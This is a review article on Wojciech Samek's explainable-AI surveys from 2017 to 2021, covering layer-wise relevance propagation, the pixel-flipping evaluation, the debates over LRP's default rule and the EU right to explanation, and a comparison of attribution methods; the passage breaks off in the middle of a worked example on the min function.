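# Wojciech Samek's surveys of explainable AI, 2017 to 2021, and their reception

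## Samek, explainable AI in 2017, and the ITU Journal article

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on making the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. It grew quickly in the 2010s, when deep neural networks overtook older methods at recognising images and speech but did not show users how they reached their results. Wojciech Samek, a computer scientist, co-wrote three widely read surveys of the field between 2017 and 2021. According to his staff page at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), he is a professor at the Technical University of Berlin and jointly heads the institute's AI department. In 2015, he and five co-authors introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. All three surveys cover LRP, so Samek was partly reviewing his own work.

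The surveys are:

- *Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Understanding, Visualizing and Interpreting Deep Learning Models*, by Samek, Thomas Wiegand and Klaus-Robert Müller, in *ITU Journal: ICT Discoveries*, a journal of the International Telecommunication Union (2017).
- *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, by Grégoire Montavon, Samek and Müller, in *Digital Signal Processing* (2018).
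- *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond: A Review of Methods and Applications*, by Samek, Montavon, Sebastian Lapuschkin, Christopher Anders and Müller, in *Proceedings of the IEEE* (March 2021).

Bibliographies date the ITU article to either 2017 or 2018, though the text is the same. The preprint appeared in August 2017, and the ITU's record dates the published version to 13 October 2017. The journal then collected its first special issue in a single volume, which the ITU's contents page dates to March 2018, with the article starting on page 39. Samek's publication list uses the collected volume's year, 2018.

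### Networks, black boxes and heatmaps

A trained image classifier is a mathematical function that takes the colour values of an image's pixels and outputs a score for a category such as "rooster". A higher score means stronger evidence that the picture contains a rooster. Layers of simple units compute the score. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labelled examples.

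An engineer can print out every weight in such a network, but researchers still call it a black box because the weights, nested through many nonlinear layers, do not show which parts of a particular picture produced the score.

A heatmap is one answer to that problem. An explanation method gives each pixel a relevance score, a number for its part in the prediction, and software can draw the scores as a coloured picture. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) uses a handwritten 3 to illustrate what the picture should contain. An outline of the whole digit would be useless as an explanation, because an 8 or a 9 shares much of it. A good heatmap marks the middle bar and also the empty space on the left, where a stroke would have turned the 3 into a different digit. Background can also matter if the classifier has come to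 rely on it.

Heatmaps of this sort are post-hoc explanations, which explain a finished model without changing it. The alternative is a self-explainable model, built from the start so that people can read its reasoning from its structure. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, deal almost entirely with post-hoc methods and leave the connection between the two approaches to future work.

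### Four reasons for explanation

Their article is as much an argument for explainable AI as a survey of it. Its stated main goal is to make readers aware that machine learning needs explanation. They argue that people need explanations to verify a system, improve it, learn from it and comply with the law.

The case for verification rests on a medical example, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes in full. In the mid-1990s a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk, they scored 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. But another system under test, which learned readable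 rules, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The researchers needed to know how patients would fare without this treatment, but the records showed how they fared after it. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home asthmatics who needed intensive care to survive.

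In Samek and colleagues' retelling, the patients have asthma and heart problems, while the rule that Caruana and colleagues report concerns asthma alone. The researchers discovered the error by reading the rule-based system, not by explaining a neural network, and reasoned that the networks must have learned it too. They could have repaired that one fault, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what other faults of the same kind the networks had. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a self-explainable model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up separate curves for single features and a few pairs of features, and a doctor can delete or redraw any of them. The model learned the asthma pattern again, and it scored 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, which is much less readable. The example is good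 evidence that unexamined models are dangerous, but it favours self-explainable models as the remedy over the post-hoc methods that the ITU article goes on to present.

The article's discussion of improvement gives better support for post-hoc methods. Samek and colleagues point out that two models can be equally accurate and still rely on quite different features. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017), which they cite, shows this for programs that sort newsgroup posts by topic. A neural network classified 80.19% of the test posts correctly, and a support vector machine working from word counts classified 80.10% correctly. Heatmaps showed the difference between them. The support vector machine gave weight to words such as "the" and "of", and it treated the name "henry" as a sign of the topic space because 79% of the name's occurrences in the training posts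 were in that topic. The network relied mostly on words related to the topic. A developer could not have determined from test accuracy which model to trust on new material.

Samek and colleagues begin their argument about learning from AI systems with the game of Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind, beat the top player Lee Sedol in a game in which the 37th move was decisive. The professional Fan Hui said no human would play that move. Samek and colleagues treat this as a transfer of knowledge from machine to people, and expect the same in physics, chemistry and biology, where researchers want to know the law behind a prediction as well as the prediction itself. The Go example supports their argument less than it seems to, because players could study the move on the board without an explanation of the network, but the point about the sciences does not depend on it.

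The legal argument concerns liability and the rights of people such as rejected loan applicants. A court can hardly assign blame for a wrong decision that no one can reconstruct. Samek and colleagues state that the European Union has adopted a "right to explanation", a claim that was disputed in 2017. The dispute is discussed below, after the methods.

### Two methods and two questions

The article presents two ways of computing a heatmap. Sensitivity analysis scores each pixel by how much the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. LRP starts from the output score and distributes it back through the network, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share.

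Sensitivity analysis and LRP can explain the same decision very differently. Samek and colleagues use a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers, which the network classifies correctly. LRP marks the red comb and wattle. Sensitivity analysis, they argue, would mark the flowers, because changing those pixels in the right way would uncover more of the bird and raise the score, even though no one would call yellow flowers evidence of a rooster. Sensitivity analysis shows what to change to make the picture more or less like a rooster, while LRP shows what in the existing picture led the network to classify it as one. A user who wants to know the grounds for a decision therefore needs LRP.

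LRP scores can also be positive or negative, depending on whether a pixel or word counts for or against the predicted category. Sensitivity analysis, in the form used here, measures only how strongly the prediction reacts to a change in that pixel or word.

### Pixel-flipping

A heatmap that looks sensible to a person may still misrepresent the model. What a tester wants to measure is faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects what the model actually relies on. The test in the ITU article is known as pixel-flipping, and for an image it runs as follows:

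1. Run the model on the image and note the score for the predicted category.
2. Compute a heatmap with the method under test.
3. Rank the regions of the image from the highest relevance to the lowest.
4. Destroy the top region, for instance by filling it with random values, and run the model again.
5. Go on down the ranking, noting the score after every step.
6. Average the resulting curves over many images, and do the same for the rival method.

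If the heatmap has found what the model relies on, the score drops quickly. The method with the steeper average fall wins.

The name comes from the original version, which appeared in the paper that introduced LRP, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015). Bach and colleagues flipped pixels in handwritten digits from black to white or the reverse. Flipping the highest-scored pixels of a 3 soon turned it into an 8, while flipping pixels with scores near zero had little effect for a long time. Pixels in photographs have no such natural opposite, so in their 2015 paper Samek and colleagues replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values. They chose random values because they wanted a region to count as relevant if destroying it in any arbitrary way lowers the score. They replaced 100 squares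 per image, 15.7% of its area, and repeated the procedure ten times to even out the effect of chance.

### What the experiments found

The image experiment in the ITU article used GoogleNet, a leading image classifier of the time, and the first 5,040 pictures of a standard ImageNet collection. The score fell much faster when LRP chose the squares than when sensitivity analysis did. Individual heatmaps also favored LRP. For a picture of a volcano, LRP marked the shape of the mountain, while sensitivity analysis put high values on plain sky.

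The earlier paper gives a fuller comparison, with different networks and three image collections. It also includes deconvolution, another method of projecting a network's output back onto the image, and a random ordering of squares as a baseline. LRP came first and deconvolution second on all three collections. Sensitivity analysis did worse than the random ordering on one collection, which came from outside the network's training data. Samek and colleagues suggest that small local changes in the score mean little in regions where the network has not been properly trained.

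For text, Samek and his co-authors used a neural network that sorts newsgroup posts and deleted words instead of squares, again starting with the most relevant. Over 4,154 documents, accuracy fell further with LRP's ranking than with that of sensitivity analysis. The underlying study by Arras and colleagues started from 4,963 documents of at least 100 words and deleted up to 50 words from each. The 4,154 may be the ones the network classified correctly before any words were deleted, since this test starts with such documents. The choice of method matters little to someone who wants only the main keyword, because the two methods picked the same most relevant word in 81.9% of a sample of 1,165 documents. They picked the same top four words in only 4.0%.

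LRP can identify evidence against a decision. In one post correctly classified under medicine, which contained "sickness" and "discomfort" but also "astronaut" and "Shuttle", LRP marked the last two words as evidence against the medical category. Arras and colleagues tested this ability by taking documents that the network had misclassified and deleting the words that LRP had marked as the strongest evidence against the true topic. Accuracy rose. Deleting the words with the lowest sensitivity scores changed accuracy less than deleting words at random, which suggests that those words had played no part in the classification.

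In the video experiment, a support vector machine working on blocks of motion had recognised a clip as showing sit-ups. LRP marked the blocks around the upper body and the frames in which the person moved up or down. The article shows no sensitivity analysis heatmap and no deletion test for this experiment. The abstract describes an evaluation of both methods on three tasks, but the article compares them on only two.

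The two wins support the claim that LRP is the better guide to what these particular networks relied on, but they do not show that sensitivity analysis is wrong about what it measures. All these tests come from the inventors of LRP, although Samek and colleagues argue that the procedure does not favour it, because ranking regions by relevance assumes nothing about how LRP computes its scores. They also concede that sensitivity analysis addresses a slightly different problem. Pixel-flipping tests what the current prediction rests on, which is what LRP is meant to explain, and not the question about the flowers. A photograph dotted with squares of noise also resembles nothing in the training data, so the score may fall partly because the picture is strange and not only because evidence has been lost.

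### Was there a "right to explanation"?

Samek and colleagues make the legal claim twice, and in their conclusion they write that the right "has become part of European law". They cite a 2016 paper by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU adopted the regulation that year, but it did not apply until May 2018.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi had already objected in 2017, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. The regulation mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in a recital, a part of the preamble that is not binding on its own. Its binding articles give people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues read this as a right to learn how a system works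 in general, not why it made a particular decision. Their argument was strong on the text alone, and the ITU article presented a disputed right as settled.

The EU Court of Justice later moved the law closer to what Samek and colleagues had assumed. In Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that such a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It found that a complex formula is not enough, but that telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result may be. That is closer to the question behind sensitivity analysis than to the one LRP answers.

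The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further and explicitly names a right to explanation. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation if the decision relied on one of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, in fields such as employment and credit. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article prescribes no technical method for obtaining this information. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the article applies.

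## The 2018 tutorial: interpreting a learned concept and explaining a single decision

The second survey began as a tutorial at ICASSP 2017, a signal-processing conference. It went online in October 2017 and appeared in the journal's 2018 volume. The ITU article had argued that people need explanations. In *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) show how to compute them, with formulas and default settings. They devote the second part to LRP and admit that the selection leans towards their own view.

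The tutorial first distinguishes "interpretation" from "explanation", two words that the field used loosely. An interpretation maps an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into a domain that people can make sense of. An explanation is the set of features in that domain that contributed to the decision on a particular example. For instance, an interpretation shows what a typical boat looks like according to a network, while an explanation shows why the network classified a particular photograph as a boat. Both depend on an input that people can read, such as pixels or words. Undocumented measurements do not qualify, nor do word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language program.

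The tutorial covers only post-hoc methods and aims for a "functional" understanding of how a network's outputs depend on its inputs. It leaves aside a "mechanistic or algorithmic" understanding of the network's inner workings, which later mechanistic research took up. LRP uses the weights and activations of every layer, but its heatmap describes only the input.

### Building a prototype of a class

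The tutorial's method of interpretation is activation maximization, a search for the input to which the network responds most strongly. For a class c, the search maximizes

log p(c | x) − λ‖x‖²

Here p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to the class given the input x, the penalty ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared input values, and λ sets the penalty's weight. A program changes the pixels step by step in the direction that raises the total fastest. The resulting picture is a prototype of the class. Because the penalty pushes values towards zero, prototypes of image classes are mostly grey, with a few edges and colour patterns in strategic places. They can look unnatural even though the network responds strongly to them.

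One refinement replaces the penalty with an "expert", a model p(x) of how likely an input is to occur in real data. The search then maximizes log p(c | x) + log p(x). By Bayes' rule, this sum equals log p(x | c) plus a constant, so the prototype is the most probable input for the class, to the extent that both models are correct.

Good density models are hard to learn, so another refinement uses a generative model instead. Its decoder g turns a code z, a short list of random numbers, into a picture. The search finds the code that maximizes log p(c | g(z)) − λ‖z‖². The penalty now favours probable codes, which do not always produce probable pictures, so the result is only an approximation. Montavon and colleagues tried all three versions on a three-layer network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network classified every prototype with full certainty, but only the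 versions with the expert or the decoder produced sharp, realistic digits.

The realism therefore comes from the added model, not the classifier. If the expert fits its own data too closely, log p(x) dominates the sum and the search returns a plausible picture almost regardless of what the classifier has learned. A classifier that responds to a stray mark could still yield a flawless prototype. Montavon and colleagues therefore consider a crude expert, such as one that only favours natural colours, sufficient for checking a model. They advise against a crude expert for learning about a concept that the network already predicts correctly, because it lets the search drift far from real data.

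A single prototype also cannot represent a varied class. Penalizing distance from a reference picture would make the search local, but as the penalty grows, the prototype turns into the reference picture and carries no information. It is then more useful to explain which features of that picture make it an example of the class.

### Formulas for relevance

Let f(x) be the network's score for a class and Rᵢ the relevance of input feature i. Sensitivity analysis squares the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each feature:

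Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

These scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, so they break down the function's steepness at x rather than its value. This is why sensitivity analysis marked the flowers in the ITU article's rooster example.

Simple Taylor decomposition divides up the value. It needs a root point x̃, an input for which the score is zero, and ideally one that differs from x only in lacking the object. Approximating f by a linear function around that point gives

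Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ, taken at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

For most functions these terms leave out part of the score. They are exact for a rectifier network without biases, the constants that a unit adds to its sum. A rectifier unit outputs zero for a negative sum and the sum itself otherwise, so the whole network is linear within each of many regions, and doubling the input doubles the output. The root point can then lie next to the origin in the same region as x, and the formula shrinks to "gradient times input":

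Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ) · xᵢ

A feature is relevant if it is present in the input and the network reacts to it. But on MNIST, 38% of the relevance was negative, far more than the share of pixels that are evidence against the digit. Montavon and colleagues attribute this to the root point, a nearly empty input that is too unlike the digit.

LRP avoids choosing a root point for the whole network. Its basic requirement is conservation: each unit passes on exactly as much relevance as it has received, so the scores in every layer add up to f(x). Many rules meet this requirement. The tutorial concentrates on the alpha-beta rule. Let zⱼₖ be the activation of unit j multiplied by its weight to unit k in the next layer, and let zⱼₖ⁺ and zⱼₖ⁻ be its positive and negative parts. Unit k then sends unit j the share

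Rⱼ←ₖ = (α · zⱼₖ⁺ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ⁺ − β · zⱼₖ⁻ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ⁻) · Rₖ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

and Rⱼ is the sum of the shares that unit j receives. Take a unit with relevance 1, one input that excites it and one that inhibits it. With α = 1 and β = 0, the exciting input receives 1 and the inhibiting input nothing. With α = 2 and β = 1, they receive 2 and −1. On MNIST, the setting α = 2 made 5% of the relevance negative and picked out real defects, such as a broken loop in an 8. With α = 3 the figure rose to 30%, and negative relevance appeared in seemingly random places.

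### Why the tutorial recommends α = 1, β = 0

Montavon and colleagues recommend α = 1, β = 0 as the default for hidden layers because they can derive it from deep Taylor decomposition, which applies a separate Taylor decomposition to each unit instead of one to the whole network.

The derivation assumes that the relevance of unit k is its activation times a positive constant, so the relevance behaves like a rectifier unit with rescaled weights. The derivation finds a root point by reducing all the inputs with positive weights by the same fraction until the unit just switches off. Such a point always exists if the unit's bias is zero or negative, which is one reason the tutorial advises training networks with such biases. The unit is linear while it is active, so the expansion is exact. The expansion gives each input a share of the relevance in proportion to the input's positive contribution,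 which is the α = 1, β = 0 rule.

The same step works one layer down only if the relevance of unit j is also its activation times a constant. The formula yields a product aⱼcⱼ, but cⱼ is not strictly constant because it depends on aⱼ through two nested sums. Montavon and colleagues consider this dependence indirect enough to ignore, and the derivation relies on that approximation at every hidden layer.

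### The maximum of two numbers

The tutorial compares the methods on a small rectifier network that computes the larger of two positive numbers:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, ½·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + ½·max(0, x₂ − x₁) + ½·max(0, x₁ + x₂))

At the input (3, 2), the three hidden units output 1, 0 and 5, and the network outputs ½ + 0 + 2½ = 3. A small change in x₁ changes the output by the same amount, while a small change in x₂ has no effect. The gradient is therefore (1, 0), and gradient times input gives (3, 0).

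LRP with the default rule sends ½ to the first hidden unit and 2½ to the third. The first unit has a positive weight only for x₁, which receives the whole ½. The third unit divides its 2½ in the ratio 3 to 2, so x₁ gets another 1½ and x₂ gets 1. The result is (2, 1), which also adds up to 3. The difference between the methods is clearest near the line x₁ = x₂:

| Input | Output | Gradient times input | LRP (α = 1, β = 0) |
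|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 3 | (3, 0) | (2, 1) |
| (2.51, 2.49) | 2.51 | (2.51, 0) | (1.265, 1.245) |
| (2.49, 2.51) | 2.51 | (0, 2.51) | (1.245, 1.265) |
| (2, 3) | 3 | (0, 3) | (1, 2) |

The two middle inputs are almost the same and have the same output, but gradient times input moves all the relevance from one number to the other. The LRP scores hardly change. Montavon and colleagues use the term continuity for the property that nearly equivalent inputs have nearly equivalent explanations. They measure it by the largest ratio of the change in scores to the distance between two inputs. For gradient times input, this ratio is about 177 for the middle pair and grows without limit as the inputs approach the line. For LRP it never exceeds about 1.41 in this network. Deep rectifier networks have so many linear regions that gradient methods constantly encounter such boundaries.

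An explanation can be continuous without being right. At (3, 2), setting x₂ to zero leaves the maximum at 3, so x₂ arguably should get no relevance. The LRP scores also depend on how the network computes the maximum. A network that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) gives the same output for all positive inputs, but the same LRP rule then assigns scores of (1, 2) at (3, 2), giving the smaller input most of the relevance.

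That ranking would fail the tutorial's other criterion, selectivity, which requires the highest scores to go to the features with the strongest effect on the output. The tutorial tests selectivity with pixel-flipping. Removing x₂ first has no effect on the output, while removing x₁ first lowers it to 2. On an MNIST network, with patches of 4 by 4 pixels set to black, LRP and guided backpropagation both did better than sensitivity analysis and simple Taylor decomposition. Guided backpropagation sends a signal back through the network and discards negative values on the way. The best result came from LRP with α = 2, β = 1, not from the recommended default. Montavon and colleagues credit this setting's ability to represent negative evidence, which stays in the image during the test and lowers the network's output further.

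### The horses and the copyright tag

The tutorial illustrates model checking with the newsgroup comparison that the ITU article also cites and a case from PASCAL VOC, a contest in recognising objects in photos. The second case comes from *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), which compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds summary statistics of many small image patches to a linear model. The tutorial names the 2012 edition of the dataset, but the team fine-tuned the network on the 2012 pictures and measured performance on test pictures from 2007.

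The network was clearly better overall. Its mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures that contain an object above those that do not, was 72.12%, against 59.99% for the Fisher vector classifier. For horses the two were almost level, at 81.60% and 80.45%, but LRP showed that they reached these scores differently. In the tutorial's example, the network relied on the outline of the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on a copyright tag at the edge of the picture.

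According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the contest's organisers and participants had overlooked these tags for years, although a heatmap of one test picture can be enough to reveal the problem. When a model gets the right answer from an accidental cue, Samek and his co-authors call this a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was reacting to its questioner.

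The tag cannot account for the whole score on horses, because *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports similar tags on about 20% of the horse pictures. Many of the others came from horse shows, where the hurdles were decisive features. The same study also tested the tag's effect directly, which gives stronger evidence than the heatmap alone. The Fisher vector classifier missed the horse when the tag was removed, while the network's prediction stayed the same. When the tag was added to another picture, the classifier detected a horse that was not there.

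Deep networks can make the same mistake. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes VGG16, a standard deep network, trained on the 2007 pictures. The explanation for a horse image also gave the watermark high relevance. Montavon and colleagues suggest removing the watermark from the training pictures, or adding it to pictures of other classes, and retraining.

### The dispute over the default rule

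Bach and colleagues produced the Fisher vector heatmaps with the ε-rule, not the tutorial's default α = 1, β = 0 rule. The ε-rule divides relevance according to positive and negative contributions together and adds a small constant to avoid division by zero. The horse case therefore does not depend on the default rule, which later met a serious objection.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing heatmaps by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output, and checking whether the heatmap changes. If it does not, it cannot be explaining what the network has learned. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the α = 1, β = 0 rule fails this test and proved why. At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix without negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches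 a matrix of rank 1, which turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. Software usually rescales heatmaps before displaying them, which removes the remaining difference in scale. The heatmap then depends on the picture and the lower layers, but not on the class the user asks about.

In VGG16, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical. Sixt and colleagues also sent random vectors back through the networks in place of real relevance scores. Even in a six-layer network, the default rule turned them into vectors pointing in practically the same direction. The vectors also converged under the tutorial's alternative, α = 2, β = 1. They did not converge under gradient times input, or under DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When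 the team removed that interaction from DeepLIFT, the vectors converged there too.

In an early sign of the problem, the tutorial advises using few fully connected layers, because relevance can otherwise lose its connection to the predicted concept. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) cite this advice as evidence that the method's inventors had reported the behaviour themselves. They criticise later studies for adopting the method's ideas without looking for the cause.

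They themselves criticize the theory behind the rule. A Taylor expansion in a rectifier network is valid only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. They prove that if the root points are constant within a region, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to a form of gradient times input, the kind of method it was meant to improve on. If the root points vary with the input, a suitable choice of them can justify any heatmap. In a small network with random weights, each of the four rules they tried placed some root points in the wrong region. This refutes a general guarantee that the rules choose valid root points, but it does not show how often the error occurs in trained networks.

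Sixt and Landgraf also re-examined a defence of the rule by Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Samek, who had tested it on a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes. The heatmaps highlighted the right objects, and Arras and colleagues suggested that the convergence problem might matter only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network and compared 1,000 heatmaps. Changing the question changed which objects were highlighted, but asking for an explanation of a wrong answer did not. The question enters this network before the layers that determine the answer, so a heatmap can change with the question even if it doesn't depend on the answer being explained.

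Binder, Weber and colleagues, including Samek, Montavon and Müller, replied for the LRP side in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). They criticised using the randomization check to rank methods. Heatmaps score higher on this check the more they change after randomization, so pure noise scores very well, and gradients in deep rectifier networks resemble noise. Randomizing the upper layers also leaves part of the network's behaviour intact, so a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same. Units with large activations still tend to dominate the output, and some networks have skip connections that carry signals past the randomized layer.

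Binder and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet pictures with blurred copies. Several LRP variants were better at identifying regions that mattered to the prediction than the gradient methods that do well under randomization. Guided backpropagation was also better than those methods, although Sixt and colleagues had found that its heatmaps did not change when they randomized the last layer. Doing well on this test therefore does not prove that a method takes the upper layers into account.

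The reply is convincing about rankings, but it does not justify the default rule. Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's weights should change its explanations, and they endorse the check as a yes-or-no test. The cat and spaniel heatmaps came from an intact network, so flaws in randomization cannot account for them. For their own VGG16 heatmaps, Binder and colleagues used different rules in different layers instead of the tutorial's default. Sixt and colleagues had tested an earlier mixture, which kept the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, and found only a partial improvement. In VGG16, the upper layers could brighten or dim coarse areas of the heatmap but not change the details within them.

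Researchers still disagree about what such heatmaps show. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that they represent the input information used in a decision and do not score the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that methods that modify the backward pass often fail the randomization check, and gives guided backpropagation as its example. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the objections to the check but still uses it as a supplementary test. Its own variant of LRP produces almost the same heatmaps before and after randomization.

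## The 2021 review: four families of methods compared

The third survey, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020), went online when the field was already crowded, and its glossary lists more than 40 methods. It sorts the main ones into families, compares three of them on the same networks and shows how they relate mathematically.

In the review, the tutorial's distinction between interpretation and explanation becomes one between explaining a model as a whole (global explanation) and explaining a single prediction (local explanation). The review concentrates on local, post-hoc methods. Samek and colleagues call their point of view "slightly biased", since they often draw on their own work.

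As the tutorial had noted, gradients are unstable in deep rectifier networks. When Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. The four families of methods in the review work around this problem in different ways.

### Four ways of scoring features

Local surrogates replace the network, in the neighbourhood of the input x, with a simpler model that people can read. The best-known example is LIME. It draws many inputs ξ from around x, runs the network f on them and finds the weights v of the linear model that minimizes the average of

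[f(ξ) − Σᵢ vᵢξᵢ]²

Feature i then gets the relevance Rᵢ = vᵢxᵢ.

Occlusion removes one feature or patch at a time and records how much the output drops:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x without feature i)

The review treats Shapley values as a broader kind of occlusion. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. To apply them to a model, one starts with no features, adds the features one by one and records how much each changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Because the number of orders grows so quickly with the number of features, programs such as Kernel SHAP test only a sample of combinations and fit a linear surrogate to the results. The occlusion and surrogate families therefore overlap.

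Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four plausible axioms, but they depend on how an absent feature is defined. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show this with a diabetes model that uses only three of ten available features. The seven unused features score zero if absent features take a fixed baseline value, but they get credit if the output is averaged over patients who share the known feature values. The review mentions both definitions and sets absent features to zero in its own theoretical comparisons.

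Gradient methods of the third family average the gradient over many points. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a reference input x̃ to x and adds up the gradient along the way:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ, taken at x̃ + t(x − x̃)) dt

These scores add up to f(x) − f(x̃). SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with a little random noise.

The last family is LRP, for which the review applies different rules in different layers. One of them, the newer LRP-γ, gives extra weight to positive contributions, whereas the tutorial's default rule discarded negative ones.

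Samek and colleagues put everything else under "other methods", including self-explainable models, attention mechanisms, and methods that explain a prediction through concepts instead of input features. TCAV, for example, takes a direction in the network's inner activations that corresponds to a concept, such as a colour or a material, and measures how the output changes when the activations shift in that direction.

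### The test on two networks

The experiment compares occlusion, Integrated Gradients and LRP, but not LIME, on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another standard image classifier. Occlusion uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and Integrated Gradients uses five steps from each of five random points near zero, which smooths the result.

For pixel-flipping, Samek and colleagues filled the removed pixels by inpainting, which continues the surrounding picture into the gap. This partly answers the objection that damaged pictures look strange to the network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) had also raised that objection in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients.

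All three methods did much better than a random ordering. The score fell by far the fastest at first with Integrated Gradients, but then the decline stalled. Samek and colleagues explain that the method finds the pixels the network is most sensitive to, but not the whole pattern it recognises. In a picture of a Greater Swiss mountain dog, removing 10% of the pixels eliminated most of the score, though the dog looked almost intact. Integrated Gradients had in effect produced an adversarial example, an image whose visible content clearly disagrees with the network's output. Occlusion and LRP steadily removed the visible evidence until none was left.

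The review treats the stall as a weakness of Integrated Gradients. But if the network does depend on scattered pixels, a heatmap that finds them is faithful to the network, even if it means little to a person.

The other two measurements were the file size of the compressed heatmap, as a stand-in for readability, and speed:

| | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients (smoothed) | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
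| File size in bytes, VGG-16 | 698 | 5,795 | 1,828 |
| File size in bytes, ResNet-50 | 694 | 5,978 | 2,928 |
| Explanations per second, VGG-16 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 204.1 |
| Explanations per second, ResNet-50 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 188.7 |

File size is a crude measure because a blank heatmap would score best, and occlusion's files are small because its patches are large. LRP's clearest advantage is speed, since it needs only one pass back through the network, while the other methods run the network many times. But LRP also needs access to every layer and a suitable architecture. Occlusion works even on a model available only through an online service.

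As in the earlier tests, inventors of LRP ran the comparison, and their team also chose the settings for the competing methods. Sundararajan and colleagues say Integrated Gradients normally takes 20 to 300 runs of the network. The review used 25 runs split over five paths, so each path got only five. More runs might have improved the heatmaps and would certainly have taken longer, so the speed ranking is more reliable than the comparison of quality.

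### Why the methods disagree

The review shows that for a linear model, f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, occlusion, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients from zero and the simplest LRP rule all give feature i the score wᵢxᵢ. If the model adds up a separate nonlinear function of each feature, occlusion and Shapley values still give the same scores.

In deep rectifier networks the methods no longer all agree, and occlusion differs from Shapley values and both forms of Taylor decomposition. If the network has no biases, Integrated Gradients from zero and the simplest LRP rule both reduce to gradient times input, the method whose sudden jumps the tutorial had criticised. This is why the experiment started Integrated Gradients from random points instead of zero. The more elaborate LRP rules correspond only to deep Taylor decomposition, whose foundations Sixt and Landgraf later disputed.

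The disagreement is easy to see in a function that Sundararajan and colleagues discuss, min(x₁, x₂), which gives the smaller of two numbers. Someone with two left gloves and three right gloves, for example, has two pairs, so the input is (2, 3) and the output is 2. The reference is zero.

- **Occlusion** gives (2, 2). Taking away either kind of glove leaves no pairs, so each kind scores 2 − 0 = 2.
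- **Shapley values** are (1, 1). Whichever kind arrives first makes no pairs, and the other then raises the number from 0 to 2. Each kind arrives second in half of the orders, so its average is 1.
- **Integrated Gradients** gives (2, 0). On the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 3), x₁ is always the smaller number, so the gradient is (1, 0) all the way. The scores are 2 · 1 and 3 · 0.

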